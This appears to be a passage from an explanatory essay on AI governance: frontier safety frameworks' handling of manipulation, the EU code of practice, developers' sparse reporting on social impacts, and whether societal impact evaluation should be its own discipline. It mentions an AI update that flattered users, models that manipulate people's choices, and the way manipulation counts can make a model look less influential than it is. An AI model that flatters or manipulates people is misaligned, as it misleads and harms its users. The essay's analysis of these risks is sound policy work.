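Before releasing a model that had reached the threshold, Google would have to add safeguards and write a *safety case*, an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, which others can assess. But the April 2026 update of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* gives no number for "substantially", so an evaluator who finds that a model moves people's investment choices by 10 points can't tell whether that meets the threshold. Google calls the threshold exploratory and warns that it may change considerably.

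The update also recommended stronger security to keep insiders and well-resourced groups from stealing a manipulative model. It introduced lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe, but none covers manipulation. Because the manipulation threshold applies only to misuse, it would not cover unintended flattery like that of the GPT-4o update, however many people the flattery affected.

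Google and OpenAI reason similarly about manipulation, though their decisions differ. Google expects the harm to develop relatively slowly and thinks society can defend itself, which resembles OpenAI's argument about solutions from society. Google concludes that very costly security isn't justified, whereas OpenAI left the risk out of its framework.

### The European code

OpenAI has since restored harmful manipulation to its published policies. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* lists manipulation with cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, the same four risks listed in the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI says it designed the framework to meet legal requirements in places including the EU and California. Regulation therefore seems a likelier reason for the change than new evidence about persuasion.

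OpenAI says that the Preparedness Framework remains in use and that the new document builds on it. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework after its Astra model neared the critical threshold for cyber-attacks. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 version, which leaves out persuasion.

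Samwald, Bengio and colleagues led the drafting of the safety and security chapter of the European *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they describe the code as a voluntary way for companies to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. The chapter covers only the most advanced models.

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains that companies following the code must always assess the four named risks, and must reduce and reassess any that are unacceptable. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation, adds that companies must write scenarios of how each risk could arise in practice. They must also look for other risks, such as harm to public health or democratic processes, so a company can't ignore a threat to elections just because it doubts that the threat is manipulation.

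The evidence a company chooses to submit will matter a lot. In Google's experiments, a count of manipulative techniques was a poor guide to influence, so a company that submitted only that count could report an improvement without having made its model any less influential.

The code's duties continue after release. Companies have to monitor these models in use, let external evaluators examine them, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees such models. The law firm BCLP lists a reporting deadline of two days if a model has caused serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

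Deadlines like these work well for events with a clear date, such as the failure of a power company's control system. But if a chatbot gradually persuades thousands of people to distrust their doctors, the deadline has no obvious start date, and there may be no single conversation that anyone would report. Monitoring would have to detect the pattern instead, even though rare signs are hard to count in chat logs.

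### What developers report

Regulation may matter so much because companies publish little about social impacts voluntarily. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers published when releasing models, and 248 later sources, mostly from outsiders. They checked whether these covered seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who prepare data or moderate content.

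Each report received a score from 0 to 3 on each subject. A 0 means no evaluation, and a 1 means a vague mention, such as "we check for bias". A 2 means concrete results with little explanation of the method, and a 3 means enough detail for a reader to understand the evaluation properly. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations averaged 2.64. The developers' average presumably includes reports published after release, because companies' release reports averaged only 0.56.

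The table shows average scores for release reports from five companies. The last column covers all seven subjects.

| Company | Bias | Sensitive content | Environment | Working conditions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.13 | 0.67 | 1.30 |
| Meta | 1.50 | 1.75 | 2.75 | 0.00 | 1.18 |
| OpenAI | 1.47 | 1.29 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.74 |
| Anthropic | 1.22 | 1.33 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.51 |
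| Mistral | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.32 |

The gap between 0.77 and 2.64 exaggerates the difference between developers and outsiders. Reuel and colleagues found outside studies by searching for evaluations of these seven subjects, so nearly all of them contained something to score. Developers got a zero for any subject they skipped, but the outside average included no zeros for studies that nobody carried out. The scores also measure how fully a report describes an evaluation, not how good the evaluation was, so a detailed account of a flawed bias test could score 3.

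The trends within companies are harder to dismiss. Meta described its bias tests in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its latest release in the study. Average scores for reporting environmental impact fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later, though the first figure comes from only four models. These companies had shown they could report it, so difficulty alone can't explain the decline.

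One of ten developers interviewed said that, given the political climate, bias was "something we downplay". The same developer said that companies often run evaluations only if these "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". That fits the return of manipulation to OpenAI's policies. But ten people can't represent the industry, and few came from outside Europe and North America.

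Outsiders can fill some of the gaps. They can test a model for bias without the developer's help, but they can't find out how much its moderators earn. Only 8% of developers' release reports covered working conditions, and there were almost no outside studies of the subject. One interviewee said some computing providers won't even reveal a data centre's postcode, which researchers need to estimate its environmental effects. Outside evaluators also concentrate on popular American and Chinese models.

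Despite its title, the study leaves out most of what societal impact evaluation covers. Reuel and colleagues counted only what a developer can often assess before release. They deliberately excluded effects on people and society, such as changes in trust or inequality, because these depend on how people use a model. Developers who publish so little about the easier subjects in the study probably publish even less about whether their users become lonelier or lose a skill.

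### The case for a separate discipline

One response to this neglect would be to make societal impact evaluation a discipline of its own, with its own training, funding and journals. The main argument for doing so is that it studies something different from capability evaluation. In the hypothetical electricity grid where every control room relied on the same model, tests of the model or of individual operators would have missed the danger, so someone has to study the grid as a whole. The division isn't always so clear, though. The Boston biology trial, for example, was about a dangerous capability but still had to study people.

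That trial also weakens the argument that the field should stand apart because its methods differ. Benchmark designers rarely need control groups, while the main finding of the Oxford medical trial depended on one. But anyone who measures uplift needs control groups too. The need for them is at least as good a reason to train capability evaluators to run experiments as to separate the fields.

A better argument for a separate field is that effects need to be tracked over time. As the contest with expert persuaders showed, most of an effect can fade within a year, so one measurement isn't enough. A team that has to test every new model before release will always have something more urgent to do than contact last year's participants. Researchers with separate, long-term funding could keep following up with them.

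Studies of real people also have different ethical requirements from tests of a model. An evaluator can feed a model an invented user's delusions as often as she likes, but researchers working with real people have to limit the risk to them, as the filter in the personal advice trial did, even if this leaves some questions unanswered. Planning such studies takes experience in weighing that risk against what researchers might learn. Universities and hospitals already have ethics committees for this, so the need for such experience is a stronger reason to work with them than to found a new field.

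Evaluators of model capability mostly create their own data by running tests, but the dispute over young workers depended on payroll records, job advertisements and a census survey, which other people had collected for other purposes. Analysts have to know what those records leave out, because someone who knew only the payroll data could easily have overestimated the national gap.

### The case against

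That dispute also supports the case against a separate field, because economists conducted it with methods they already had. Gastroenterologists ran the Polish and Norwegian studies of deskilling without a new discipline, and the formula for the probability of causation comes from epidemiology. A separate field might spend years relearning lessons about self-selection, such as that lonely people choose to talk to chatbots for longer.

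Existing fields don't have everything they need, however. Psychologists know how to measure attachment, but the companionship trial also needed someone who could control the chatbot's warmth. Psychologists and AI researchers therefore have a reason to work together, which they can do without a new discipline.

Another objection is that separation could leave researchers who study people without access to models. For example, outsiders can't check whether the flattering GPT-4o update distressed people, because OpenAI holds the conversations. But working beside capability evaluators doesn't guarantee access either. The UK AI Security Institute still depends on developers for chat logs. An agreement giving researchers access to those logs would help more than putting the two groups in the same organisation. The warmth trial didn't have this problem because it used an open model.

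Security institutes may also do more good by concentrating on severe risks, which is roughly the view British ministers took when they narrowed their institute's remit. To test this with invented numbers, suppose AI creates a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 100,000 people, an expected toll of 100 deaths a year. Suppose also that bad health advice from chatbots kills one in a million of their 300 million users each year. That is 300 deaths a year, but they would fall well below OpenAI's definition of severe harm and might not appear in any statistics.

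The institute could still be right to work on the attack. University researchers can run trials of health advice, but very few organisations can combine secret intelligence with tests of unreleased models. If the chance of the attack were 1 in 100, the attack would also have the higher expected toll. These are reasons to divide the work, but only if somebody else has the money and access to study the health advice.

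### One science of evaluation

*Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger et al., 2025) instead argues for a common science of evaluation that covers both how models behave and how systems perform in the real world, and draws lessons from fields such as aviation and medicine. Drug development shows how this can work. Chemists, doctors and epidemiologists have different training, but they all study the same drug. If patients start reporting heart problems after a drug goes on sale, researchers can look for the cause in the laboratory and test the next drug for it.

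The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by an international group of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warns that a system's performance in tests before release doesn't reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in practice, a problem it calls the "evaluation gap". Narrowing this gap requires both test results and measurements of real-world effects for the same systems, so separate disciplines could each do excellent work without narrowing it. Reuel and colleagues similarly suggest that future research could link models' tendencies to their effects on society.

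Tests of AI models and studies of people often cover different models, so evaluators rarely have the equivalent of different studies of the same drug. Giving studies of people their own long-term funding would help with the timescale, but it would worsen this mismatch if the two groups of researchers stopped coordinating which models they study. A developer could help by keeping old versions available to researchers after withdrawing them from the public.

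The persuasion study in *Science* shows what a combined approach can achieve. Its researchers needed control over the models to separate the effect of model size from that of instructions, and they needed thousands of conversations with real people to measure either effect.
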